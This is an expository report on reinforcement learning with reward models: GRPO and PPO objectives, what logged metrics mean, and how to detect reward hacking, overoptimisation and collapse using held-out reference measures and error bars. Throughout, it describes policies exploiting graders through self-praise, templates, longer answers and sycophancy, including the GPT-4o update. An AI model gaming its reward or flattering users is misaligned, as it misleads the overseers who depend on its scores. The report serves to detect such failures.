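# Training dynamics of reinforcement learning with a reward model

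## The training loop and the quantities it logs

In reinforcement learning with a reward model, a separate model scores a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually apply this method after the language model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. They used it in early chatbots to fit human preferences between replies, and now also use it for mathematics, sometimes with a general-purpose language model as the grader.

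Training optimizes the reward model's scores, which only approximate quality, so a run can go wrong while its reward curve keeps climbing. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, mentions a run whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's rewards came from programs, which are generally harder to exploit than a learned score, so a run with a reward model needs at least as much monitoring. That monitoring relies on the log, the numbers that the training program writes out at every step.

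### One training step

The policy is the language model being trained. Each step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes several answers, called rollouts, to each prompt, picking each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the probabilities it assigns. The reward model gives each rollout a numerical score. The program uses these scores to calculate each rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than some baseline. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. Finally, the program logs averages over the batch and begins the next step with the adjusted policy.

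The amount of training in one step varies between runs. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on 384 prompts per step with 8 rollouts each, 3,072 rollouts in total, and 35 steps made one pass through the data. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a widely copied recipe, used 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each and made 16 parameter updates per step. "Step 100" therefore means quite different amounts of training in these two runs, and step counts from different reports should not be compared without the batch sizes.

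Most current recipes descend from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each token, PPO takes the ratio $\rho$ between the token's probability under the policy as it now stands and its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. It then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function holds $\rho$ inside the given range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective gives no further credit once a token's probability has grown by 20 per cent, which stops one batch from moving the policy too far. The limit falls unevenly, as Yu and colleagues point out: a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while for a token at 0.9 the limit would be 1.08, which is no limit at all. They raised the upper $\varepsilon$ to 0.28 for this reason.

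PPO gets its baseline from a value model, an extra network, typically about the size of the policy, that predicts the reward to come. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed it. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt. If a group of $G$ rollouts has rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

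$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the rollout receives this number, so training reinforces filler in a high-scoring answer with the same weight as the line that solved the problem.

The traditional brake on all this is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the starting model. The training then maximises

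$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence (a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved) and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, subtracted the penalty from the reward token by token, expressly to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. The rationale appears in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023): a reward model has learned from a particular range of texts, and the penalty holds the policy near that range. Shao and colleagues moved the penalty into the loss, with $\beta = 0.04$.

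Many recent recipes, including *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, set $\beta$ to zero. Zero is also the default in Hugging Face's widely used training library, whose documentation page, *GRPO Trainer*, cites several studies, including *DAPO*, as evidence that the penalty is unnecessary. But *DAPO* used a rule-based checker, chosen because reward models are prone to exploitation, so its results are weak evidence for removing the penalty when the reward is learned.

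### Reward models and rule-based verifiers

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Developers train it with one of two losses, depending on the labels they have.

If each example answer carries a label, $y = 1$ for correct and $y = 0$ for incorrect, the reward model can learn as a classifier. A sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, squeezes its output into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

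$$-\,y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The loss is largest for confident mistakes. Giving a wrong answer $p = 0.99$ results in a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.9 for $p = 0.6$. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model on 58,700 answers to mathematics problems. The model reads the question and a reference answer along with the answer to grade.

Human preferences come as comparisons, so the loss for them works on pairs. With $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other,

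$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person prefers one answer to the other, so a gap of 1 means a 73 per cent chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 means 95 per cent. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, and Ouyang and colleagues had to shift their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. A mean reward of 2.3 under one pairwise reward model therefore can't be compared with 2.3 under another. The scores also have no maximum, whereas a classifier's score can't exceed 1. They don't closely fit people's preferences either. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the preferences of labelers whose data they weren't trained on 69.6 per cent of the time, and the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time.

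A rule-based verifier is an ordinary program. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. Hong and colleagues tested one, Math-Verify, on labelled answers. Of the 360 answers it accepted, 345 (96 per cent) were right, but it recognised only 63 per cent of the 549 right answers, because it rejects correct answers in unexpected formats. A small language model acting as judge recognised 99 per cent of the right answers, and 90 per cent of the answers it accepted were right. Accepting wrong answers matters more in training than on a static test, where the judge may look like the better grader. The policy is rewarded for every wrong answer that the grader accepts, and thousands of rollouts per step amount to a search for such answers. Verifiers can be exploited too, because a program that checks only the final answer also rewards guesses and fabricated reasoning,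 as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

In this report, a language model judge counts as a reward model if training maximises its scores. A run is fixed-reward if the reward model's parameters never change, and co-trained if the program updates them as well as the policy's. Shao and colleagues tried updating the reward model between rounds of training, and Hong and colleagues update it within every step.

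### Small score differences and full-size updates

Suppose four rollouts for one prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Later in the run, four rollouts for the same prompt score 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. The mean is now 0.985 and the standard deviation is about 0.0112, but the advantages are the same.

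Subtracting the mean cancels any shift in the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any stretching or shrinking, a property that *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) states in general form. Some implementations divide by $n-1$ when they compute the standard deviation, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does. This would give about ±1.16 and ±0.39, again for both groups. Implementations also tend to add a tiny constant to the denominator as a safeguard. The safeguard isn't needed here, and a constant of 0.0001 would only change 1.34 to 1.33 for the high-scoring group.

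When the mean reward reaches 0.985, the reward curve is nearly flat and there is almost nothing left to gain, but the updates remain as large as when the scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. They now depend on whatever separates a score of 0.97 from 1.00, which might be a real difference in quality, noise, or a slight bias in the reward model toward confident closing sentences. Unlike noise, which pushes in a different direction each time, a consistent bias worth only 0.01 produces full-size updates in the same direction at every step.

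*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true quality plus noise, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$. The variance in a group is then roughly $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise, so when the true differences are small, the division inflates mostly noise. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a pairwise reward model, leaving out the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent. Leaving it out made little difference on mathematics with binary, deterministic rewards. The chat result is not the strongest evidence, because GPT-4o judged the answers, but it agrees with the algebra. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related bound, in which the minimum error in a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance.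 For a given level of noise, halving the standard deviation of the scores therefore quadruples that minimum error.

Without the division, the advantages in the example would be ±0.3 and ±0.1 early on and ±0.015 and ±0.005 later, which is twenty times smaller. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the handling of this standard deviation as the main difference between the three methods. Hugging Face lets users turn the division off or divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. Runs that differ in this setting can still log identical reward curves.

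Suppose now that all four rollouts score 1. Every numerator and the standard deviation are zero, and by convention the advantages are zero too. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the gradient then vanishes, leaving only the KL penalty if there is one. In a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found zero-variance groups in 58.8 per cent of 16,882 steps. The share rose from 53.6 per cent early in the run to 61.8 per cent late. Yu and colleagues discard such groups and sample new prompts to replace them.

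With a right-or-wrong verifier, a prompt that the policy always answers correctly drops out of training because all its answers get the same score. A learned score with many decimal places almost never produces an exact tie. Four equally good answers might score 0.9991, 0.9993, 0.9994 and 0.9996, and their advantages will be nearly full size unless the constant in the denominator is large compared with the spread of the scores. A reward-model run therefore lacks a natural stopping point, which seems an underrated reason why such runs keep changing after they have stopped improving.

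### What each logged number measures

Mean reward is the average score over the batch. It measures the proxy reward, which the policy is trained to increase, so a rise doesn't show whether the policy has improved at the intended task. Yu and colleagues found that even with a rule-based reward, the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on a validation set. When the reward is a weighted sum (of correctness and format, for example), the total also doesn't show which component is changing, so each component needs its own curve.

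The spread of reward should show how much the rollouts for a prompt differ in score, but the name `reward_std` is used for two quantities. Hugging Face computes it over the full batch, whereas the training library Swift computes it within each group and then averages. If every rollout for one prompt in a batch scores 0.2 and every rollout for the other scores 0.9, the full-batch figure is 0.35, but the within-group figure, which is the one that matters for GRPO, is zero. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a practitioner's guide, rightly calls the within-group spread the most important number in a GRPO run, but identifies it with Hugging Face's `reward_std`, which the current documentation defines over the full batch. A safer metric in Hugging Face's logs is `frac_reward_zero_std`, the share of samples whose group has no spread, though with a learned reward it will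 be near zero for the reason just given.

The loss deserves less attention than it usually gets. At the first update on a fresh batch, every ratio $\rho$ equals 1 and the advantages in each group sum to zero, so the reward part of the original GRPO loss is zero no matter how much the policy is about to learn.

KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so the logged value is an estimate from the rollouts. The plain log-ratio has the right average but can be negative for single tokens. For example, a token with probability 0.1 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference contributes −1.61. GRPO as first published uses $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi - \log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi) - 1$ instead, which has the same average but is never negative, and gives 2.39 for that token. *Future-KL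 Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the gradient of this estimator is biased, so an accurate KL plot does not guarantee a correct penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the plain log-ratio works as a penalty inside the reward but has an expected gradient of zero inside the loss. In the loss, it therefore does not pull the policy toward the reference on average, whatever the value of $\beta$.

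The KL curve can be missing or misleading. Hugging Face logs KL only if $\beta$ is above zero, so runs without a KL penalty have no curve. Some reports give KL per token and others per answer, and 0.01 per token is 10 for an answer of a thousand tokens. If the program resets the reference model during training, as the iterative version of GRPO does, the curve starts again from zero and no longer shows the distance from the original model. KL also doesn't measure whether the policy has improved. A policy that has learned to solve equations can be as far from the original model as one that has learned to flatter the grader.

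Entropy measures how undecided the policy is about its next token. At each position it is $-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$ over the vocabulary, and the log shows the average over all tokens in the rollouts. Entropy is 0 when the policy is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two tokens. A steep early fall is called entropy collapse. The rollouts for a prompt become nearly alike, and exploration stops. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and links it to poorly calibrated confidence. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, entropy explosion, in which randomness overwhelms the learning signal. Between these extremes, the slope is hard to interpret. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that performance rises as entropy falls, while Yu and colleagues got their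 best results with entropy rising slowly. Entropy can also fall whether the policy is settling on correct methods or on a trick.

Response length is the mean number of tokens per rollout. In the *DAPO* run, answers grew longer while accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from near zero to 50 per cent, so von Csefalvay's claim that a steady drift in length almost always indicates reward exploitation is too strong for reasoning tasks. Yu and colleagues sensibly read length together with validation accuracy. Rollouts cut off at the length limit count as exactly that long, so the mean doesn't show how many were truncated. The share of truncated rollouts should be reported with the mean, and it is worth checking whether truncated answers score differently from finished ones.

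Clip fraction is the share of tokens whose ratio $\rho$ has left the permitted range. It shows how hard the updates press against their limits and nothing about their direction. If the program makes only one update per batch, $\rho$ is still 1 when the update happens and the clip fraction is zero by construction. An alarm for too little clipping, such as the one in von Csefalvay's example code, would then go off at every step of a healthy run, if it looked at zeros. (The word "clipped" in Hugging Face's `completions/clipped_ratio` refers to truncated answers, which have nothing to do with this.)

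Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on problems that are never used in training. It is the only commonly logged quantity that can reveal when the reward is misleading. It is logged less often than the others because each evaluation takes time, and it is also noisy. At 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with one attempt at each of 30 problems, and about 2 with 500 problems. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it was expanded from 36 examples to 500. Accuracy also does not measure anything the answer key leaves out, such as whether the explanation makes sense.

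### Exploitation, overoptimisation and collapse

A reference measure is a measure of quality that plays no part in the training, such as held-out accuracy. Many papers call it "gold". The three words in the heading all describe relations between the proxy reward and a reference measure, and papers use them loosely.

Reward exploitation, which most papers call reward hacking, is a rise in the proxy reward through outputs that are no better, or are worse, by the reference measure. Wang and colleagues reserve "reward hacking" for cases where true quality declines, but the definition here also includes runs where the reference measure stops improving while the proxy reward keeps rising. In overoptimisation, the reference measure first rises with the proxy reward, then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Collapse is a large and lasting fall in the reference measure, whatever the cause.

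The following four runs are invented. Each cell gives mean reward and held-out accuracy.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 40% | 0.50 / 40% | 0.50 / 40% | 0.50 / 40% |
| 100 | 0.65 / 46% | 0.66 / 48% | 0.66 / 48% | 0.64 / 47% |
| 200 | 0.80 / 47% | 0.79 / 52% | 0.80 / 51% | 0.72 / 50% |
| 300 | 0.90 / 47% | 0.90 / 48% | 0.98 / 11% | 0.24 / 12% |
| 400 | 0.96 / 47% | 0.95 / 45% | 0.99 / 3% | 0.11 / 4% |

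Run A shows exploitation without decline. After step 200, its reward rises by 0.16 while its accuracy doesn't improve. Run B shows mild overoptimisation, and someone who kept the policy from step 200 would have lost little. Run C meets all three definitions, since its accuracy rises and then falls almost to zero while its reward approaches the maximum. Run D collapses without exploitation. Its reward and accuracy fall together, as might happen after an entropy explosion or a software fault. Someone who looked only at the reward column would notice a problem only in Run D. Runs A and B have nearly the same reward curve, and Run C looks the most successful.

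The diagnosis of Run A is the least certain. Its answers may have become clearer in ways that raised the reward model's scores but that checking against the answer key could not detect. Only reading the rollouts would show whether this happened.

*Over Optimization*, Lambert's chapter in an online textbook, distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, which is easily confused with it. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised policy does get higher scores from the reward model, but those scores are a faulty measure. Scoring responses to new prompts with the same reward model can therefore expose overfitting but not overoptimisation, because an overoptimised policy will score highly on those too.

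In one real case, no falling curve signaled the problem. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that agreed with nearly anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that a reward built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards in training. The offline benchmarks looked good, and users in comparison tests preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it felt off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

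## Measuring quality with something the policy is not trained on

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models an LLM judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bonus for irrelevant features, and noise. The log records only the sum, so if mean reward rises by 0.1, quality may have risen by 0.1, or the bonus may have risen by 0.3 while quality fell by 0.2.

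In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter policies on science questions, with an LLM judge scoring each answer against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for that prompt). One run used only a random half of the criteria at each step. After 600 steps, the training judge credited the two policies with 89.5 and 88.3 per cent of the criteria on test questions, while a stronger judge credited them with 46.0 and 53.4 per cent respectively. The policy that scored slightly higher with the training judge was more than seven points worse according to the stronger judge.

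### Choosing a reference measure

For tasks with an answer key, held-out accuracy is the best first choice. It takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and has no learned bias toward a particular length or tone. But it is sensitive to how answers are formatted. In the test by Hong and colleagues, the checker Math-Verify recognised 63 per cent of right answers. If its error rates carried over, a policy with a true accuracy of 58 per cent would score about 38 per cent. If training then taught the policy the expected format and recognition rose to 90 per cent, measured accuracy would climb to about 53 per cent without the policy solving any more problems. Measured accuracy can also fall because the policy has drifted into a format that the checker can't parse, so reading some of the rejected answers is useful after a sudden drop.

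Stories and medical advice have no answer key, so researchers sometimes measure quality with a larger "gold" reward model. They can query it without limit, and they treat its scores as the truth. But the gold model often also labels the training data for the smaller reward model, which then learns the gold model's mistaken preferences. Comparing the two models' scores can't reveal those shared mistakes. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a 32-billion-parameter evaluator that agreed with 79 per cent of its source labels, which came from votes on Reddit stories. They later had a different judge compare 80 pairs of stories from policies that the evaluator had ranked, and it chose the story from the higher-ranked policy 42 times, little better than chance.

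An experimenter who adds a known bias to a judge can keep the unaltered judge as the reference, as Wang, Hao and colleagues did. The gap between the two scores then measures the added bias exactly, but any bias the judge already had is in both scores and cancels out. A team that knows of one weakness in its own judge could similarly score each answer twice, once in full and once without the passage suspected of exploiting that weakness.

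Most teams without an answer key will probably rely on independent LLM judges. Yang and colleagues used one from a different developer than the training judge. It cost twenty times as much, which they could afford for periodic evaluations but not for every rollout. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used three judges from three developers and counted a criterion as wrongly credited only if all three rejected it, so its figures are more likely to understate exploitation than to overstate it. Using more than one judge is worth the money because judges can disagree about whether a policy has improved. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) used a Claude model and a GPT model to rate small policies' answers to the same prompts at successive checkpoints. In the most aggressively trained run, the two ratings moved in opposite directions in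 9.4 per cent of the comparisons, each of which a single judge would have recorded as a gain or a loss.

Human ratings come closest to measuring what the training is meant to improve, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and raters disagree with one another. A policy can also learn to please people, as it did with the users who preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Few teams could afford human ratings at every checkpoint, so a modest number is best used to check the automatic judge, preferably on answers from late in the run.

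### How a reference measure can mislead

A reference judge may share the proxy's faults even if it is a much stronger model. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a policy trained on medical questions with its starting model. Their three judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the training rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when they rated the answers without it. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and the trained answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. A panel that applies the training rubric can catch a judge that misapplies it, but can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

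The result without the rubric isn't neutral either, because the instructions told the judges to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That wording may explain some of the reversal, and only human ratings of the same pairs could show how much.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also withholds the rubric from the judges. Two judges from different model families see the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, which they score from 1 to 10. The paper argues that a policy could not raise this score by replaying the training signal. That seems right for tricks that work only on the rubric, but all the judges involved could share a preference for long answers or a confident tone.

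Wang, Hao and colleagues trained one policy with a judge that gave a bonus for self-praise and another without the bonus. The self-praising policy scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the other. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark in which an LLM compares answers in pairs, with 10.5 against 8.5. They suspect that the benchmark's LLM evaluator shares some of the preferences that the policies had learned to exploit. Someone who used Arena-Hard as the only reference measure would have picked the policy that was worse at following instructions.

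It also matters which outputs a judge has been tested on. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail decisions in each field. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over passes and fails. But the answers came from GPT-4 models, and the rubrics were different from those in training. Even the weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine. It disagreed with the panel more as the policy trained, but no expert had labelled the policy's answers, which were eventually about four times as long as at the start. Raychev and colleagues' evaluator was also tested on different outputs from those it later rated. Its 79 per cent agreement was on stories written by people, and in one of the runs it later rated highly, 94 per cent of the policy's stories opened with the same line.

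If a judge is always half a point too strict, its whole curve is half a point too low, but the rises and falls are still right. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the size of the gap between proxy and reference and look only at whether the two curves diverge. They acknowledge that this fails if the judge's error changes with the outputs. For example, if a judge takes off half a point for bullet lists and the share of answers with lists grows from 10 to 90 per cent, the mean score falls by 0.4 with no change in quality. To guard against this, Yang and colleagues also checked which criteria the training judge was wrongly crediting, and found that the policy was relying on templates.

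### Ratings from two evaluators

Some evaluators compare answers in pairs, and the results then often appear as Elo ratings, as in chess. The usual model for fitting them is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}},$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the ratings of two checkpoints. As with the scores of pairwise reward models, only differences matter, so whoever does the fitting sets one rating to zero. A second evaluator's ratings come from a separate fit with its own zero point.

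Two evaluators' ratings are on different scales, even when both fits set the same starting checkpoint to zero, so the difference between them can't be read as the amount of exploitation. Suppose the proxy judge prefers checkpoint 200 to the starting model in 90 per cent of comparisons, and the reference judge prefers it in 70 per cent. The ratings are 382 and 147. Both judges favour the later checkpoint, and the difference of 235 might only mean that the reference judge is less consistent. The ratings also depend on which other checkpoints are in the pool.

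Changes in a rating within one fit are meaningful. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference rating fell from 803 to 502. These opposite changes are evidence of divergence, but the gap of 1,005 between the two ratings at step 320 is not meaningful. One can measure how much two evaluators disagree by giving them the same pairs of answers and counting how often their verdicts differ.

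### Sampling error

Suppose a checkpoint solves 58 per cent of 500 held-out problems with one attempt at each. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar problems, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{500}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval is about twice that on either side, from roughly 54 to 62 per cent.

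This error has two sources. The 500 problems may be easier or harder than average, and the policy may have been lucky or unlucky in its answers to them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. With $K$ answers per problem, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{problems}} + V_{\text{answers}}/K}{n}},$$

where $V_{\text{problems}}$ is the variance in difficulty between problems and $V_{\text{answers}}$ is the average variance between answers to the same problem. More answers shrink only the second term. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a particular distribution of difficulty fits real results well, and this distribution splits the variance evenly. Eight answers per problem then reduce the error from 2.2 to 1.7 points, and unlimited answers would reduce it only to 1.6. Treating the 4,000 answers as 4,000 separate problems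 would give 0.8, which is far too small.

During a run, the main question is mostly whether accuracy has changed, and testing every checkpoint on the same problems makes a change easier to detect. A hard problem is hard for both checkpoints, so most of its effect cancels in the difference. If $d_i$ is the change in the share of correct answers on problem $i$, the standard error of the average change over $n$ problems is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(d_i)/n}$. The table assumes an even split of the variance and a correlation of 0.9 between the two checkpoints' chances of success on each problem. The correlation is a guess, but it is consistent with Wang's measurements on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

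| Standard error, in percentage points | 1 answer per problem | 8 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one checkpoint | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Difference between checkpoints, different problems | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Difference between checkpoints, same problems | 2.3 | 1.0 |

A difference needs to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On MATH500, with eight answers per problem, Hong and colleagues report 58.05 per cent for their co-trained run and 57.55 per cent for a run with a rule-based verifier. The difference of 0.5 points is about half its standard error, so it isn't evidence that either run was better. Sampling more answers per problem wouldn't be enough, because the choice of problems alone leaves a standard error of 0.7 points. For a 0.5-point difference to be twice its standard error, the test would need around 8,400 problems with eight answers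 each. Even then, the result would apply only to these two runs, and repeating the training with another random seed could reverse it.

Hong and colleagues also report that accuracy in their fixed-reward run fell from 58 per cent to below 52. If both measurements use the same problems, a fall of 6 points is nearly six standard errors with eight answers per problem, and 2.6 with one. If they use different problems, with one answer to each, it is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

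True standard errors are often larger than these formulas suggest. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. Even if the true error were 2.5 times the figure in the table, the six-point fall would still be too large to explain by sampling error.

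Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature so that the policy nearly always gives its most likely answer. This changes the behaviour under test, and it can turn variation between answers to the same problem into variation between problems, which averaging over more answers to each problem can't remove.

An accuracy curve measured on the same problems throughout can be smooth and still be several points off because, as Wang points out, its wiggles reflect only the variation in answers. The highest point of a noisy curve is also usually above the true accuracy. If accuracy never changed over thirty evaluations with one answer per problem, the best checkpoint would still appear about 3 points above the true level, and the apparent decline afterwards would look just like mild overoptimisation. Sampling new answers from the checkpoint at the apparent peak shows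 whether the peak was real. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints also reduces the noise. When Wang compared two training runs on a 500-problem coding benchmark, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

### How often to evaluate, and on what

Yang and colleagues evaluated every 20 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues every 25, and Raychev and colleagues every 10. Since steps differ in size, the number of evaluations per run is more informative. It ranged from about 20 to 50.

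Evaluating only at the start and end of training can miss a decline. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge, the score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, rose from about 0.23 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The first and last scores alone would show only an improvement. The decline is small enough that the peak could be due to chance, but the judge panel's scores for the run also peaked in mid-training.

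For a given budget, frequent small evaluations seem better than rare large ones, provided they all use the same problems. Neighbouring results can be averaged later, but a gap of 200 steps between evaluations can't be filled in. An extra evaluation also makes sense whenever the proxy reward jumps.

At least one test set should come from outside the training data. A policy can learn habits that suit the training prompts and their criteria, and these may look like quality until the criteria change. In Yang and colleagues' medical runs, the average reward on training prompts late in training was about 98 per cent whether or not criteria were randomly omitted. On HealthBench's hard questions, which share no prompts with the training data, the stronger judge scored the ordinary run at 28.2 per cent and the run that omitted half the criteria at 30.1 per cent.

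The test shouldn't be too far from the training task, however. If a policy trained on medical questions gets worse at poetry, it may have specialised rather than exploited the reward model. New prompts and new criteria on the same subject are a better test of exploitation, and a distant benchmark can be run alongside them to detect general damage.

Overlap between test and training prompts is easy to miss. Yang and colleagues drew some of their science training prompts from the same source as their test set, ResearchQA, and only 368 of the 703 test prompts were absent from training. Because they had saved the policy's answers, they could recalculate every result on those 368. The trends were the same and slightly stronger.

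### What to store for later scoring

A thousand answers of a thousand tokens each take up about 4 megabytes, while one copy of an 8-billion-parameter policy at 16-bit precision takes up 16 gigabytes. It is therefore reasonable to keep every evaluation answer and a sample of training rollouts, and to save the weights less often. Raychev and colleagues' training script saved answers every 10 steps and weights every 50. Saved answers are enough to try a new judge or drop contaminated prompts. Testing new prompts or generating fresh answers to check an apparent peak requires the weights, so the checkpoints around the peak are worth keeping.

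The record for each answer needs the training step, a permanent prompt identifier, a sample number, the full text and a flag for whether the answer hit the length limit. The record for each score needs the judge's exact version, the grading instructions and the raw verdict, with one entry per criterion if there is a rubric. The prompt identifiers matter most, because without them nobody can calculate the paired errors above or find failures on individual prompts that don't show up in checkpoint averages.

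Raychev and colleagues report how gaps in their records limited their analysis. Their table of wins and losses had no prompt identifiers, so they couldn't account for comparisons that shared a prompt or check whether the proxy and the reference agreed on individual answers. Their notes list a response limit of 2,048 tokens, but the surviving script has 1,500, and they couldn't recover the actual settings for every run. Some of their KL values were smoothed before they were saved, and the originals are missing. Abahana's files name the company behind each judge but not always the model, so the model names in the paper are the defaults.

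Commercial judges are a particular risk because their developers update and withdraw them. If a judge changes halfway through a run, the reference curve may jump for reasons unrelated to the policy. If the team has saved the policy's answers, it can rescore them all with the new judge and redraw the whole curve.

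## Reward and accuracy curves with a fixed and with an updated reward model

In August 2025, Hong and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained the same policy with three sources of reward. One run used the rule-based verifier Math-Verify, another used a fixed learned reward model, and the third used the same reward model but updated it at every step. The run with the fixed reward model collapsed, and the other two didn't. That result looks solid, but their explanations for it are less certain.

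### The reward model and the three runs

The reward model, VerifyRM, is a classifier built from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model specialised in mathematics, and it sees the reference answer when it grades. To train it, Hong and colleagues had 11 language models answer 5,917 problems, then graded all 65,087 answers with both Math-Verify and a small judge model, Qwen3-4B. They kept the 58,738 answers on which the two graders agreed, which is 90.2 per cent of the total, although the paper gives the agreement rate as 87.2 per cent. This filter removes many wrong labels, but also the unusual answers that are hardest to grade. The models that wrote the answers had never trained against VerifyRM.

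VerifyRM's accuracy was tested on the public benchmark from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Yan, Jiang and colleagues gathered answers from 22 models, had at least two people check each one, and kept one right and one wrong answer to each of 1,000 questions. Of these 2,000 answers, 1,098 are to mathematics questions. VerifyRM graded 89.42 per cent of the mathematics answers correctly, compared with 79.93 per cent for Math-Verify and at most 84.38 per cent for four xVerify verifiers, some of them several times larger than VerifyRM. Qwen3-4B graded 94.2 per cent correctly, calculated from its published counts of right and wrong verdicts.

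Five general-purpose reward models, which don't see the reference answer, scored between 47 and 53 per cent, no better than guessing. The test itself may partly explain this, since a preference-trained model's scores have no natural cutoff between right and wrong. But the reference answer clearly helps. When Yan and colleagues withheld it from one large Llama model, its accuracy fell from 90 to 74 per cent.

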